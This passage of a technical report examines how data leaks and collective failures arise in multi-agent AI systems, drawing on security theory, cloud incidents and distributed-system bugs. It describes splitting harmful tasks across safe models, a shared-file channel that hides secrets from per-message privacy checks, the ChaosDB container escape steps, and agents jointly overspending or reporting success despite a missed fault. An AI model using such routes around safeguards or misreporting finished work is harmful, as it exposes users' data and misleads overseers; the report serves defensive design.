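- A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell. The subject under the machine's reading head also has a right that stands for the machine's current state.
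- Each move of the machine becomes a command that replaces these rights. When the machine needs more tape, the command creates another subject.

The right that stands for the machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can predict this for every Turing machine, so no algorithm can decide safety for every protection system. There is even a single system, built to imitate a universal Turing machine, for which no algorithm can decide safety, so writing a separate algorithm for each system doesn't solve the problem.

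Restricted systems are easier. If every command performs only one operation, an algorithm can always decide. Commands can test only whether a right is present, never whether it is absent, so deleting things cannot help a leak along, and a single created subject can do the work of many. With g kinds of right, |S| subjects and |O| objects at the start, the shortest sequence that makes a leak possible has at most

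g(|S| + 1)(|O| + 1) + 1

commands. R and S with their three resources give two subjects, five objects and three kinds of right (read, write and send), so a search could stop after 55 commands.

The question is still decidable if commands may perform several operations but none can create anything, though Harrison and colleagues expected the general case to take exponential time. *Foundational Results*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, describes a specific system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented, also in 1976, in which the time needed grows only linearly with the system's size.

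Agents that start other agents fall outside the simplest case, in which each command performs only one operation. In the model by Cai and colleagues, starting a subagent adds a new member and gives it capabilities and access to resources in one step, but a one-operation command can't both create a subject and enter rights for it. Safety may still be decidable for a particular agent framework, but its designers would need to prove that themselves. An operator can avoid this problem by forbidding agents to create other agents or pass on rights while they work. The table then stays fixed, and the operator can follow its arrows to find which flows it permits.

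In the example of R and S, no right leaks in this technical sense. The contents of the records may reach S, but S's row never gains permission to read them. Harrison and colleagues foresaw such cases and modelled an indirect read with a command that briefly enters the read right and then deletes it. The matrix looks the same afterwards, but the temporary entry marks where data could move. However, an analyst has to think of adding the command, and someone who considers the notes folder harmless may not.

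### From rights to what others can observe

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined security by what users can see rather than by what rights they hold. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes anything the second group sees. To state this exactly, let w be a history of commands, each paired with the user who gave it. Write wᵤ for the output that user u sees after w, and P_G(w) for the same history with every command by group G deleted. Group G does not interfere with group G′ if, for every history w and every user u in G′,

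wᵤ = P_G(w)ᵤ.

Suppose G contains only R, and u is a courier. In one history, R writes a customer's hospital stay into a note, S reads the note, and the courier learns of the stay by email. If R's commands are deleted from that history, S finds no note and the courier's email doesn't mention the stay. The two outputs differ, so R interferes with the courier.

R would also interfere if its note contained only the word "hold" and S cancelled a booking because of it. The company wants that influence, so it cannot demand complete noninterference between R and everyone S writes to, and has to state which kinds of influence are acceptable. Goguen and Meseguer extended their definition to conditional policies, but someone still has to write the conditions. For agents that communicate in ordinary language, a condition such as "may reveal that a delivery is late but not why" is hard to check by machine,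 even though it is easy to state.

Goguen and Meseguer preferred their approach to methods that chain every potential flow to every other, because such methods produce many cases that can't occur. The 100 paths among ten agents are this kind of list. But the behaviour of language models is hard to predict, so working from the long list is still often safer.

### Secure parts and an insecure whole

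A team might test R and S separately and find each secure. McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, asked whether such results still hold when systems are connected. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), a report that McCullough co-wrote, gives an example in which they do not. The example uses a definition of security called deducibility security, under which nobody can use what the public sees to rule out any possible sequence of secret inputs.

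Machine A receives secret messages and also sends some, at times it selects. Eventually it outputs a public "stop" signal and reports publicly whether the total number of secret messages received and sent was odd or even. An observer learns nothing about the secret inputs from this, because A could always have sent one extra message. Machine B works the same way but waits for A's "stop" before reporting. Each machine is secure by the definition.

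When A and B are connected, each sends its secret messages to the other, and every message between them raises both counts by one. If they exchange three messages and nothing arrives from outside, both announce "odd". If A also receives one secret message from outside, A announces "even" and B still announces "odd". An observer who hears different announcements knows that a secret message came in from outside.

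Before A and B are connected, A's own messages act as random noise that hides its secret inputs. Once they are connected, B counts those messages too, so comparing the two announcements cancels the noise. This leaks only one bit, but Brackin and colleagues note that several slightly leaky systems can combine into a very leaky one.

The failure depends on the definition of security, and some stricter definitions still hold when machines are connected. McCullough's alternative, restrictiveness, requires that a secret input not change any part of a machine's internal state that can affect its later public behaviour. B does not meet this requirement, because a secret message just before "stop" changes B's announcement. Brackin and colleagues prove that connecting restrictive machines produces a restrictive system. They also prove a version of this result for machines that share variables instead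 of exchanging messages, which is closer to agents with a common store.

McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, mapped which properties survive which kinds of connection. In a cascade, one system feeds another and gets nothing back. With feedback, the output of each can return to it through the other. Noninference requires that if one takes any possible history and deletes all secret events, the result is also a possible history. Separability requires that every possible secret history can occur together with every possible public one. Generalised noninterference extends the idea of Goguen and Meseguer to systems that don't always respond in the same way. When both systems have the property, the results are:

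| Property | Cascade | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Separability | survives | survives |
| Noninference | survives | survives |
| Restrictiveness | survives | survives |
| Generalised noninterference | survives | depends on the systems |

McLean recommends separability because it is simpler than restrictiveness and more secure than noninference. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference still holds when systems are composed without feedback. *How and why feedback composition fails* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1996) showed that feedback is the only connection between two components that can break generalised noninterference.

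A store that every agent reads and writes creates feedback. The folder that R writes and S reads is a cascade, so these theorems give some reason to prefer one-way stores. They don't guarantee that R and S are secure, because each system must have the property before the two are connected. The team's earlier finding that S was secure applied when S read only its own notes, which contained nothing secret. The merger made S's input confidential, and S now fails the test by itself because its job is to turn notes into emails.

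McLean points out that these properties, even once proven, can disappear when engineers replace a system with a more predictable version that still meets its specification. If machine A stopped sending extra messages, for instance, its announcement would directly reveal whether the number of secret inputs was odd or even. A company that replaces an agent's model with a more consistent one could in principle lose protection in the same way, even if the new model does only things the old one could have done.

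### Tests with language models

The proofs need an exact description of how each component responds to its inputs, and nobody has one for a large language model, so researchers have tested combinations of models directly. An early example, *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024), tested an adversary who splits a harmful task into parts and gives each part to the model best suited to it. A capable model that refuses harmful requests could solve the difficult but benign parts, and a weaker model that refuses less often could do the easy but malicious ones. The combinations produced vulnerable code, explicit images, hacking scripts and manipulative tweets at much higher rates than either model alone.

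The capable model need not produce anything harmful in such an attack, so testing it alone would not reveal the danger. The attack combined one model's skill with another's willingness, rather than pooling data or credentials. Agents that share a store could do the same if a careful agent posts a general method and a less careful one applies it. In the experiment, though, an adversary planned how to divide the work, so the result shows that the combination works but gives little evidence of how often agents would arrive at one on their own.

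Answers that are harmless separately can also reveal a secret when combined. Suppose one agent tells a colleague that badge 4471 opened the door of the company's addiction clinic on Tuesday, another that badge 4471 belongs to a designer on the third floor, and a third that the third floor has only one designer. The colleague was allowed to ask each question, and no single answer identifies a patient, so limiting each answer separately cannot prevent the leak. The drawing of permitted flows doesn't show it either, because every arrow is acceptable. Goguen and Meseguer called this the aggregation problem and explicitly left it outside their theory. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) studies it among cooperating agents.

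Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured leakage along chains of two to five agents. Each agent has its own secret, receives the previous agent's output and passes its own output on. They trained small open models, the largest with seven billion parameters, on medical and financial questions, and estimated the mutual information between outputs and secrets, which is the amount that knowing one reveals about the other. With the seven-billion-parameter model on medical questions, ordinary training gave these results:

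| Agents in the chain | Average leakage estimate | Share of attempts to extract secrets that failed | Share of legitimate requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 0.21 | 0.87 |

They also derived an upper limit on what the final output can reveal. If agent i's output reveals at most εᵢ about its own secret, the last output of N agents reveals at most

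2ᴺ⁻¹ε₁ + 2ᴺ⁻²ε₂ + … + ε_N

about all the secrets together. If every agent has the same limit ε, this comes to 3ε for two agents and 31ε for five. Asif and Amiri regard their measurements as confirming the trend, but the figures fit a straight line much better than repeated doubling. Leakage roughly doubled between two agents and five, while the limit rose tenfold.

If each agent's own inputs are independent of everything earlier in the chain, standard information theory gives a tighter limit. The last output reveals at most ε_N about the last agent's secret. Once that secret is known, the output can reveal no more about the earlier secrets than the previous agent's output did, because the last agent has no other source of information about them. The total leakage is the sum of these two amounts, so repeating the argument back along the chain gives a limit of ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_N, or 5ε for five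 agents with equal limits.

Limits like these two protect a chain only if the messages are the agents' sole connection, and a shared store can break that assumption. Suppose the first agent wants to pass on a secret bit and a shared file contains a random bit. The agent sends 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. The message alone reveals nothing about the secret, so ε₁ is zero. But the second agent can read the same file, recover the secret and put it in the final output. Each message would pass a privacy check even though the whole secret gets out.

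Asif and Amiri then penalised leakage at every agent during training. In the five-agent chain, the mutual information estimate fell from 1.05 to 0.14, and the share of extraction attempts that failed rose from 0.21 to 0.70. The share of legitimate requests that succeeded fell from 0.87 to 0.81. The extraction attempts are better evidence than the estimate, because training minimises the estimate and part of its drop may come from exploiting the estimator's errors. The effect of chain length is hard to isolate because each added agent adds both a secret and a step. Lengthening the chain while keeping the number of secrets fixed would separate the two effects.

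## Cloud services that mixed up their customers

Many online services keep the data of thousands of customers on the same machines. Engineers call this multi-tenancy, and each customer is a tenant. It lets a provider use its hardware fully and repair a fault for everyone at once. The provider has to keep the tenants apart, usually with software that checks on each request whose data it may return. Tenants may be strangers or competitors, so they don't trust one another, but they all have to trust the provider. Between 2021 and 2025, this separation failed at four well-known services. Researchers found a security flaw at Microsoft. OpenAI and Asana leaked data by accident, and thieves stole credentials from Salesloft.

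### Microsoft's notebooks and the keys beside them

Cosmos DB is a database service in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Each customer account has a primary key, a long-lived password that gives full control over the account's data. In 2019 Microsoft added Jupyter Notebook, which lets customers write and run small programs to explore and chart their data. From February 2021 every new account started with the notebook switched on, according to the *ChaosDB* announcement by the cloud security company Wiz. The notebook switched off after three days if the customer didn't use it.

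The notebooks ran in containers, which are isolated compartments on a larger host machine. The hosts belonged to Microsoft, and one cluster of them served a whole region. Wiz's *ChaosDB explained* sets out how two of the company's researchers, Nir Ohfeld and Sagi Tzadik, got from their own notebook to other customers' databases in August 2021:

- Notebook code normally ran under a restricted user, but code in the language C# ran with full administrator rights. A little C# gave the researchers control of their container.
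- The firewall rules that kept the container away from internal addresses were inside the container. The researchers deleted them with one command.
- They could then query the service that supplies Azure machines with their settings. It returned the settings of Microsoft's host, along with 25 certificates and their private keys. The researchers had expected one pair of keys.
- One certificate let them log in to the software that managed the regional cluster. It listed more than 500 customer databases with their primary keys in encrypted form, and another certificate decrypted them.

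The researchers had permission to use one account, but their notebook gave them authority over every database in the cluster. This was possible because nothing outside the container enforced the firewall, and the settings service gave a customer's container information meant only for the host. Wiz's *How we broke the cloud with two lines of code* (2021) reports that the researchers also used the certificates to log in as administrators to over 100 management panels. They needed less than a week and only 6 of the 25 secrets.

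Microsoft switched off the notebook feature for all customers within 48 hours of Wiz's report. This closed the vulnerability, but anyone who had already copied a primary key could still use it, so customers also had to generate new ones. A program that still uses the old key loses access to its data, so Wiz's *ChaosDB* repair guide recommends moving every program to the account's second key, replacing the first, and then moving the programs back.

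Microsoft and Wiz disagreed about how many customers were at risk. Microsoft's *Update on the vulnerability in the Azure Cosmos DB Jupyter Notebook Feature* (2021) reports that the company's logs showed no unauthorised access except by the researchers. Microsoft notified customers who had been actively using notebooks or had created an account during the week of the research, which by Wiz's count was over 30% of all Cosmos DB customers. Wiz thought many more should replace their keys, because the hole had been open for months. On its *ChaosDB* website, Wiz answers the question of whether anyone else had exploited it with "We don't know." Microsoft's finding deserves more weight because Microsoft could search its own logs and Wiz could not, although Microsoft's statement gives only the conclusion.

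Microsoft later brought notebooks back in temporary workspaces that it deletes within an hour. In 2022 the new version also turned out to have a flaw. Microsoft (2022) explained that to exploit it, an attacker would have had to guess a random 128-bit session number and use it within the hour. Even at a billion guesses a second, the chance of guessing a particular session's number in that time is about 1 in 10²⁶. The workspaces' short lifetime also limited what an intruder could have found in them.

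A more serious flaw in the same database service became public in July 2026. Wiz's *CosmosEscape* describes a query in Gremlin, a language for searching networks of linked records, that escaped its restrictions and let Wiz's researchers run their own code on a gateway shared by many customers. The gateway had access to a signing key that could retrieve the primary key of any Cosmos DB account, in any region. It also enforced network isolation, so whoever controlled it could reach even databases on private networks. Microsoft found no sign that anyone but the researchers had used the flaw. It blocked the entry point within two days of the report in November 2025, but didn't finish the redesign that removed the key until July. ChaosDB and CosmosEscape began with different features, but both let customers run code that could reach secrets covering other customers.

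### A reply that reached the next user

On March 20, 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations in their own chat history. OpenAI traced the fault to how its servers communicated with Redis, a fast data store where they kept copies of user information so they didn't have to query the main database each time. Opening a new connection for every request would be slow, so the servers took connections from a shared pool and returned them after use.

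Replies on such a connection carry no user's name, so the server matches the next reply to the request it has just sent. Suppose Ana opens her account page and the server cancels her request after sending it but before reading the reply. Her data still arrives and stays on the connection. When the server sends Ben's request on the same connection, it reads Ana's reply and gives it to Ben. Ben's own data is then left on the connection for the next user's request.

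A user of the Redis software had reported the fault three days earlier. The report, *Off by 1* (drago-balto, 2023), includes a short program that requests an item called "foo", cancels the request, and then requests "bar" on the same connection. The program receives "foo" instead, and each later request receives the answer to the one before it.

At 1 a.m. Pacific time on March 20, OpenAI made a server change that accidentally increased the number of cancelled requests, which made the fault much more likely to cause leaks. Usually the wrong reply was of a different type from what the server expected, which caused an error instead of a leak. But when the type matched, nothing checked whose data it was. During a nine-hour window, the fault may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active. These included names, email addresses, card expiry dates and the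 last four digits of card numbers. Some subscription emails also went to the wrong people. OpenAI believes that very few users' details actually reached someone else, because the recipient would have had to open one of those emails or visit a particular account page.

The leak involved no attack and no change to anyone's permissions. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline, found the cause and sent a patch to the maintainers of the Redis software. It also added a check that data from the store belongs to the user who requested it, which catches misdirected replies whatever their cause, including those a patch misses. The check mattered because the software's first fix was incomplete, and on March 24 drago-balto could still reproduce the fault in a newer version.

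### Asana's connector for AI assistants

Asana makes software that companies use to plan projects and assign tasks. On May 1, 2025, it released a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI applications to connect to outside tools and data. According to Asana, the server lets users ask an AI assistant to find unfinished tasks, add a new one or report on a project. All the organisations that used the feature connected to the same service.

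For almost five weeks, a bug in Asana's server could show one organisation's data to users in another. UpGuard (2025), quoting Asana's notice to customers, reports that the exposure was limited to projects, teams, tasks and other objects within the user's permissions. Normally, those permissions would not include another company's projects. The server may have checked what kinds of object a user could see but not which organisation those objects belonged to. Asana has publicly described the cause only as a bug in its code, and offered customers a fuller post-mortem on request.

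Asana found the bug on June 4 and took the server offline. IsDown's *Outage in Asana*, a copy of the company's status messages, shows that Asana called the outage "maintenance" on June 5 and mentioned the bug on June 16, the day it notified customers. Asana said the bug affected roughly 1,000 of its more than 130,000 paying customers, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. There was no sign of an attack or of anyone looking at another organisation's data.

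Repairing the server couldn't retrieve data that had already left it. Asana asked customers to review what they had accessed through the server and delete anything that wasn't theirs. TechRadar also advised them to check summaries that AI tools had written during those weeks. Checking summaries is harder than deleting a stray record, because a summary may mention another customer's project without naming the source.

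The bug stayed open far longer than the nine hours at OpenAI. ChatGPT had many more users, so somebody was likely to notice sooner. The assistants may also have delayed its discovery, because an assistant that receives an unfamiliar task may include it in its answer, whereas a person who sees unfamiliar titles in a chat history will probably realise something is wrong.

### Tokens held by a chat service

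Drift is an AI chat agent from Salesloft, which sells sales automation software. Many businesses connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. The connections used OAuth tokens, credentials that let one service act in another without knowing the user's password, and Drift held the tokens for all of these businesses.

Thieves obtained these tokens and used them from August 8 to at least August 18, 2025. According to Google's advisory, they systematically exported large volumes of data from Salesforce customers. By the time The Hacker News (2025) reported the thefts, Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have lost data. Salesforce accepted the tokens because they were valid, and the check that requests came from Drift was missing or too weak to stop the thieves. They could query Salesforce directly, so they didn't need to trick the chat agent's language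 model.

Salesloft confirmed the breach on August 19 and revoked the connections between Drift and Salesforce the next day, according to the security company Field Effect. Salesforce then disabled all its connections to Salesloft products. On August 28 Google's researchers confirmed that the thieves had also stolen tokens for Drift Email. Wiz reports that the thieves had used these tokens on August 9 to enter a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. It advised treating every token connected to Drift as stolen and replacing it, including tokens for services where nobody had yet seen misuse.

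The theft could reach hundreds of companies because one provider kept their tokens together, even if each token opened only one company's data. Suppose 700 companies each guard their own token, and each has a 1% chance of having it stolen in a given year. On average, seven tokens will be stolen each year. If a single provider holds all 700 and has the same 1% chance of a theft, the average is still seven a year, but all 700 are stolen at once, about once a century. Pooling could even be safer if the provider guarded the tokens better than its customers would. But thieves will work much harder for the data of 700 companies than for that of one, so the provider's risk is unlikely to stay at 1%.

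### What carries over to agents

The notebook was risky because it was meant to run whatever code a customer wrote. Agents that can run commands need the same kind of tool, and designers tend to put it close to the data and services it has to use. Microsoft put the firewall inside the container, where an administrator could remove it. Wiz recommended enforcing the rules outside the container, and OpenAI's redesign after the July 2026 intrusion follows the same principle. In CosmosEscape, Wiz concludes more generally that a provider should treat everything inside a tenant's boundary as under the tenant's control, and keep as few resources there as possible. This rule applies equally well to an agent's sandbox because it does not require predicting what the agent will try.

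Agents for different users may also share a memory service, which could fail much as a connection pool does and return one user's notes to another user's agent. At OpenAI, most wrong replies were stopped because their data type didn't match the one expected. That protection would be much weaker here, because agents take text as input and every user's notes are text. The agent might then act on the wrong notes, for example by booking a flight for the wrong person. A check that each note belongs to the current user would catch the error before the model read anything. The check would need to run in ordinary code, because a model can't reliably identify whose notes it has received from the text alone.

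Credentials that cover several customers are the easiest parallel to recognise. A company that gives all its agents one service account repeats the design of the Cosmos DB signing key on a smaller scale, and a gateway that stores every employee's mailbox token repeats Drift's design. In both cases, an intruder who controls one component gains the access of everyone who relies on it. In its repair guide, Wiz also objects to shared keys because they leave no clear way to monitor who is using them or to withdraw one user's access. An operator who discovers that one agent has misused a shared key must therefore replace it for all of them, with the same disruption that Cosmos DB customers faced.

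### Where the comparison breaks down

Cloud customers normally don't need to exchange data with one another, so a provider can try to block every flow of data between them and aim for something close to noninterference, as Goguen and Meseguer defined it. But agents in a team, like the accounts and delivery agents in the earlier example, have to influence one another. Blocking every flow between them would stop the leak but also prevent them from cooperating.

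OpenAI could check whether a record belonged to the user who requested it, because each record had one owner. But a note in a team's shared folder may have several rightful readers, and an agent may be entitled to use it for one task but not for another. An ownership check that allowed only the author to read a note would block useful notes, while one that allowed the whole team would let the agent that writes to couriers read about the customer's hospital stay. Almost any movement of data between cloud tenants is also a breach, but data that moves between two agents of the same company may do no harm until one of them sends it outside.

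The Drift theft is a better comparison for agent teams than the other three cases. Businesses had deliberately connected Drift to their Salesforce records, and separating the two completely would have defeated the purpose. Like agents that hand work to one another, they needed a connection that exposed less when it failed, for instance one using tokens that expired sooner or gave access to fewer records.

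The cloud comparison is strongest between groups of agents that act for different people or organisations. If a law firm's agents work for two clients on opposite sides of a dispute, the agents on one client's case can share drafts and research, but the two groups should have separate stores and credentials, as two cloud tenants would. The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's ExploitGym agents, which had no more need for a shared store than rival tenants do.

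Even the law firm may not want complete separation. If an agent on one case works out how to file documents in an awkward court system, the firm would like its other agents to know. But the agent's notes could reveal the client's strategy, much as the research group's playbook revealed a project. A cloud provider can avoid this problem by refusing to move anything between tenants, while the firm has to decide which methods its agents may share between cases and who removes the client's details first.

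## Distributed systems whose correct parts failed together

The cloud services leaked because something was broken or stolen. Programs that share data can also do damage when each one follows its own rules, because together they can break a rule that covers all of them. Engineers of databases and distributed systems (programs on separate machines that work as one) have studied such failures for decades.

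### Two checks and one limit

A hospital needs at least one doctor on call. Alice and Bob are both on call, and both ask to go home. For each request, a program checks that the on-call list has at least two doctors, then removes the one who asked. If the requests run one after the other, the second fails because only one doctor is left. But if both read the list before either changes it, both succeed, and nobody stays on call. The example comes from *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL* (2012), which adapted it from earlier work by Cahill and colleagues.

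Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues (1995), in *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels*, had defined this fault as write skew. Two programs read the same items x and y, which some rule links, and then each changes a different one. With r₁[x] for "program 1 reads x" and w₁[x] for "program 1 writes x", the order of events is

r₁[x] r₁[y] r₂[x] r₂[y] w₂[x] w₁[y].

Many databases miss this fault because they check for a different one, the lost update. Under snapshot isolation, each transaction (a group of reads and writes that the database treats as one unit) works from a copy of the data as it stood when the transaction began. The database cancels a transaction if another has meanwhile changed an item that it also changes. So if two programs both read a balance of 100, and one adds 20 and the other 30, the balance can't end at 130 with the first payment missing. But the doctors' requests change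 different entries in the list, so the database detects no conflict.

Agents that spend from one budget can fail in the same way. Suppose a company lets its agents spend $1,000 a month in total and tells each agent to check the limit before paying:

| Step | Event | Total on record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent P adds up the month's payments | $400 |
| 2 | Agent Q adds up the same payments | $400 |
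| 3 | P finds that 400 + 350 = 750 is within the limit, and pays $350 for software | $750 |
| 4 | Q finds that 400 + 450 = 850 is within the limit, and pays $450 for advertising | $1,200 |

If the agents had worked one after the other, in either order, the second would have found that its payment would bring the total to $1,200, and stopped. Working at the same time, they overspent by $200, although each obeyed its instructions. If ten agents checked at the same moment and each spent the remaining $600, the total would reach $6,400. Overspending in this way is a very simple example of a collective capability that no agent has alone and no principal approved, which Reid and colleagues list among the concerns about groups of agents.

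Snapshot isolation would not catch the overspending, because P and Q each add a new payment record and neither changes the other's. Berenson and colleagues give a similar case, in which two programs each add a one-hour task to a schedule that already holds seven of the eight hours allowed. *Aurora DSQL* (2026) describes a recent Amazon database that offers only snapshot isolation. Its customers can work around write skew by designing their tables so that any two transactions that could together break a business rule must change the same item.

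The company could do this by keeping the month's total in one record that every payment must update. If P changes it from 400 to 750, Q's attempt to change it from 400 then fails, and Q has to read the new total. The update has to come before the payment because a database can cancel its own entry but can't reverse a bank payment.

Agents also leave much more time for such collisions than ordinary programs do. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may reason for seconds or minutes between reading something and acting on it, while the actions take milliseconds. Suppose other payments arrive at random, one every ten minutes on average. The chance that one arrives between a check and the payment that depends on it is about 1 in 120,000 for a five-millisecond gap and about 18% for a two-minute gap. A designer can reduce the gap to milliseconds again by having the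 payment tool, rather than the agent, check the limit.

### The DynamoDB outage

On the night of October 19, 2025, the database service DynamoDB in the Northern Virginia region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, disappeared from the internet's address directory. Many other AWS services failed too because they depend on DynamoDB. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to two copies of one automated program.

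A component called the Planner regularly writes a plan that lists which machines should receive DynamoDB's traffic. Three copies of a second component, the Enactor, apply the plans to the directory. They run independently at separate sites, so that the work continues if one site fails. An Enactor picks up the latest plan, checks once that it is newer than the last one applied, and updates the service's addresses one by one. It then deletes plans that are much older than its own. That night the steps interleaved badly:

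1. One Enactor checked its plan and began, but met unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them to every address.
3. The second Enactor started deleting old plans. At the same time, the first finally reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and replaced the new plan there with its old one.
4. The second Enactor deleted the old plan because it was many generations out of date. It had just become the live plan, so the main address no longer pointed to any machine.

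The deletion also prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. They found the cause in 50 minutes and restored the directory at 2:25 a.m., more than two and a half hours after the failure began.

Each directory update was already a transaction, so two Enactors could not leave an address with a mixture of two plans. But the first Enactor had checked its plan's age before these transactions, and that check was long out of date by the third step. Allowing each update to replace only an older plan would have stopped the first Enactor, and a rule against deleting a plan in use would have stopped the second. AWS calls the fault a latent defect, so the parts were correct only in the sense that both Enactors followed their code.

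Other parts of AWS then failed in different ways. The software that manages Amazon's rented virtual machines holds a lease on each physical server and needs DynamoDB to renew each lease. Many leases expired during the outage, and when DynamoDB returned, the software tried to renew so many at once that they expired again before it finished. The customer support site had moved to another region as planned, and it could bypass the service that supplied account data if that service didn't respond. But the service responded with invalid data, so the site locked out legitimate customers. Groups of agents have the same weakness, because software can easily detect that a note is missing but can't easily tell when a note is wrong.

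*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records a similar accident between two AI agents on a live cluster of servers. Agent A was assigned to find and repair every service running a faulty version of its software. Agent B was assigned to prepare a test copy of one of those services, which would later receive a small share of real traffic. A listed the services before the test copy existed. B then read the service's version, which was still faulty, and built the copy from it. A repaired the three services on its list, and both agents reported success. A's final check showed the new copy, but A judged it outside its assignment.

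If either agent had finished before the other began, the copy would have ended up with the right version. Giving each agent its own objects to change would not have helped, because A and B already changed different objects, and the fault arose from what they read.

### Permissions that change too late

Permissions are shared data too, so copies of them can go out of date. Google services including Drive, Photos and YouTube use a system called Zanzibar to check whether a user may open an item. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes how it answers most requests within ten milliseconds. The system keeps copies of more than two trillion permission entries in tens of data centres and usually reads a nearby copy, which may be slightly out of date.

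This creates what Pang and colleagues call the "new enemy" problem. Alice removes Bob from the readers of a document, then asks Charlie to add new text. If the server that handles Bob's next request still has the old list of readers, Bob can read the new text. In another version, Alice removes Bob from the readers of a folder, and Charlie then moves new documents into it. The documents inherit the folder's permissions, so a server that ignores the order of the two changes may let Bob read them.

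Zanzibar prevents this by giving every change a timestamp, in an order that respects cause and effect. When Charlie saves the new text, Zanzibar issues a token that contains the current time, and the service stores the token with the text. Whenever someone asks to read the text, the service sends the token along, and Zanzibar must use a list of readers at least as recent as the token. The times then satisfy

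time of Bob's removal < time of the new text ≤ time of the list used,

so the list can't include Bob. Consulting the very latest list for every request would also work, but it would require slow communication between distant data centres. Zanzibar doesn't need to know how Alice reached Charlie. She could have phoned him, and the timestamps would still be in the right order.

Agents make late revocation harder, because what an agent leaves behind keeps working after its access ends. Suppose a consultant's agent may read a client's merger folder until noon. At 11:50 it starts a subagent with a separate credential that is valid for an hour, and it saves a summary of the folder in a shared memory. At noon the client removes the agent from the folder's readers, and at 12:20 the client adds a revised price to the folder.

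Zanzibar's method keeps the agent from reading the new price. The subagent may still read it, because its credential lasts until 12:50 and the removal applies only to the agent that started it. A more up-to-date list of readers would not help, since no entry links the subagent to that agent. A five-minute credential would have expired in time, unless the subagent could renew it.

The summary contains nothing from after noon, and the agent was allowed to read everything that went into it. Bob can also remember what he read before his removal, and Zanzibar is not designed to prevent that. But the summary stays in a store where other agents, and the agent that lost its access, can find it and act on it. To end that access too, the client would need a record of which notes and subagents came from the original permission, and the software would have to check the permission again at each use.

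### How often systems fail between their parts

In *Fail through the Cracks*, Tang, Bhandari and colleagues (2023) examined 55 public reports of incidents at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and found 11 in which each system behaved correctly by its own specification and the fault lay in how the systems interacted. The 11 failures lasted from 10 minutes to 19 hours, with a median of 106 minutes. In one, a monitoring program that Google had taken out of service reported that the company's user identification system was using zero resources. A second program treated this as a forecast of the system's usage and cut its resource allowance, which disrupted YouTube and Gmail.

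The public reports gave little technical detail, so Tang and colleagues also examined 120 such failures among seven open-source systems for storing and processing data:

| Where the interaction failed | Cases | Common causes |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of data | 61 | Different assumptions about names, formats or special values |
| Configuration and monitoring | 39 | Settings that one system ignored or overwrote |
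| Scheduling and coordination | 20 | Broken assumptions about how the other system responds |

In one case, a storage system reported the size of compressed files as −1, but the program reading them required every file size to be at least zero. In 18 of the 30 configuration failures, one system silently ignored or overrode a setting meant to control how it worked with another. Agents could lose a limit such as "read only" in the same way when one hands a task to another.

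Stale information caused few of these failures. Only 5 of the 120 cases came from conflicting views of the systems' current state or resources, and only some of those were problems of timing. Most cases were disagreements about meaning, which version checks don't detect. About three quarters of the failures caused crashes, but the true share is probably lower, because people are less likely to notice and report a silent failure. Existing tests seldom covered these interactions. Only 6% of the integration tests for Spark, one of the seven systems, included another system it depends on.

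*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), known as MAST, is the best-known comparable study of AI agents. It sorted failures from 1,642 recorded runs of seven agent frameworks into 14 kinds, including disobeying the task, repeating steps, failing to ask for clarification and ignoring another agent's input. Failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. These rates are a poor guide to today's agents because the models were older, but the kinds of failure are more likely to have lasted.

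Many of these are mistakes by a single agent, whereas Tang and colleagues counted only cases in which both systems behaved correctly by their own specifications. Agents rarely have specifications precise enough to determine which one was at fault, so MAST can't show how often correct agents fail together. Yang and colleagues attribute all misalignment between agents, which made up 36.9% of failures in an early version of MAST, to stale reads and inconsistent data, but an agent can fail to ask for clarification even when all its data is current.

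Evidence from another system, CAID, is more direct. Coding agents that worked in separate copies of a project and merged their changes after a check scored 63.3%. Agents without this separation scored 55.5%, slightly below a single agent's 57.2%, so in this comparison sharing a workspace cancelled the benefit of having a team.

Separating agents causes failures too. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies the failures of agents that have private data and serve different principals. Three of MAST's failure types, including the loss of a shared conversation's history, don't occur among these agents, but new types do, such as a team never discovering what one of its agents can do.

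### Locks, retries and notices

Databases usually prevent collisions with locks or version checks. A program using locks reserves each item it uses, and others wait. Version checks let programs run without waiting, but the database cancels any whose information has gone out of date. Both methods produce a result that the programs could have produced by running one at a time in some order.

Lyu and colleagues tried both with agents on ten tasks likely to collide. They also tested their own system, CoAgent, which fixes an order among the agents at the start. When an agent changes something that a later agent has already read, CoAgent notifies the later agent, which decides whether the change matters and repairs only the affected work.

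| Method | Speed compared with one agent at a time | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Locks | 1.04 times | 0.81 deadlocks per trial, in which agents wait for each other |
| Cancel and retry | 0.93 times | 0.95 cancellations per trial, and 1.83 times as much text to process |
| CoAgent | 1.4 times | 1.15 times as much text to process |

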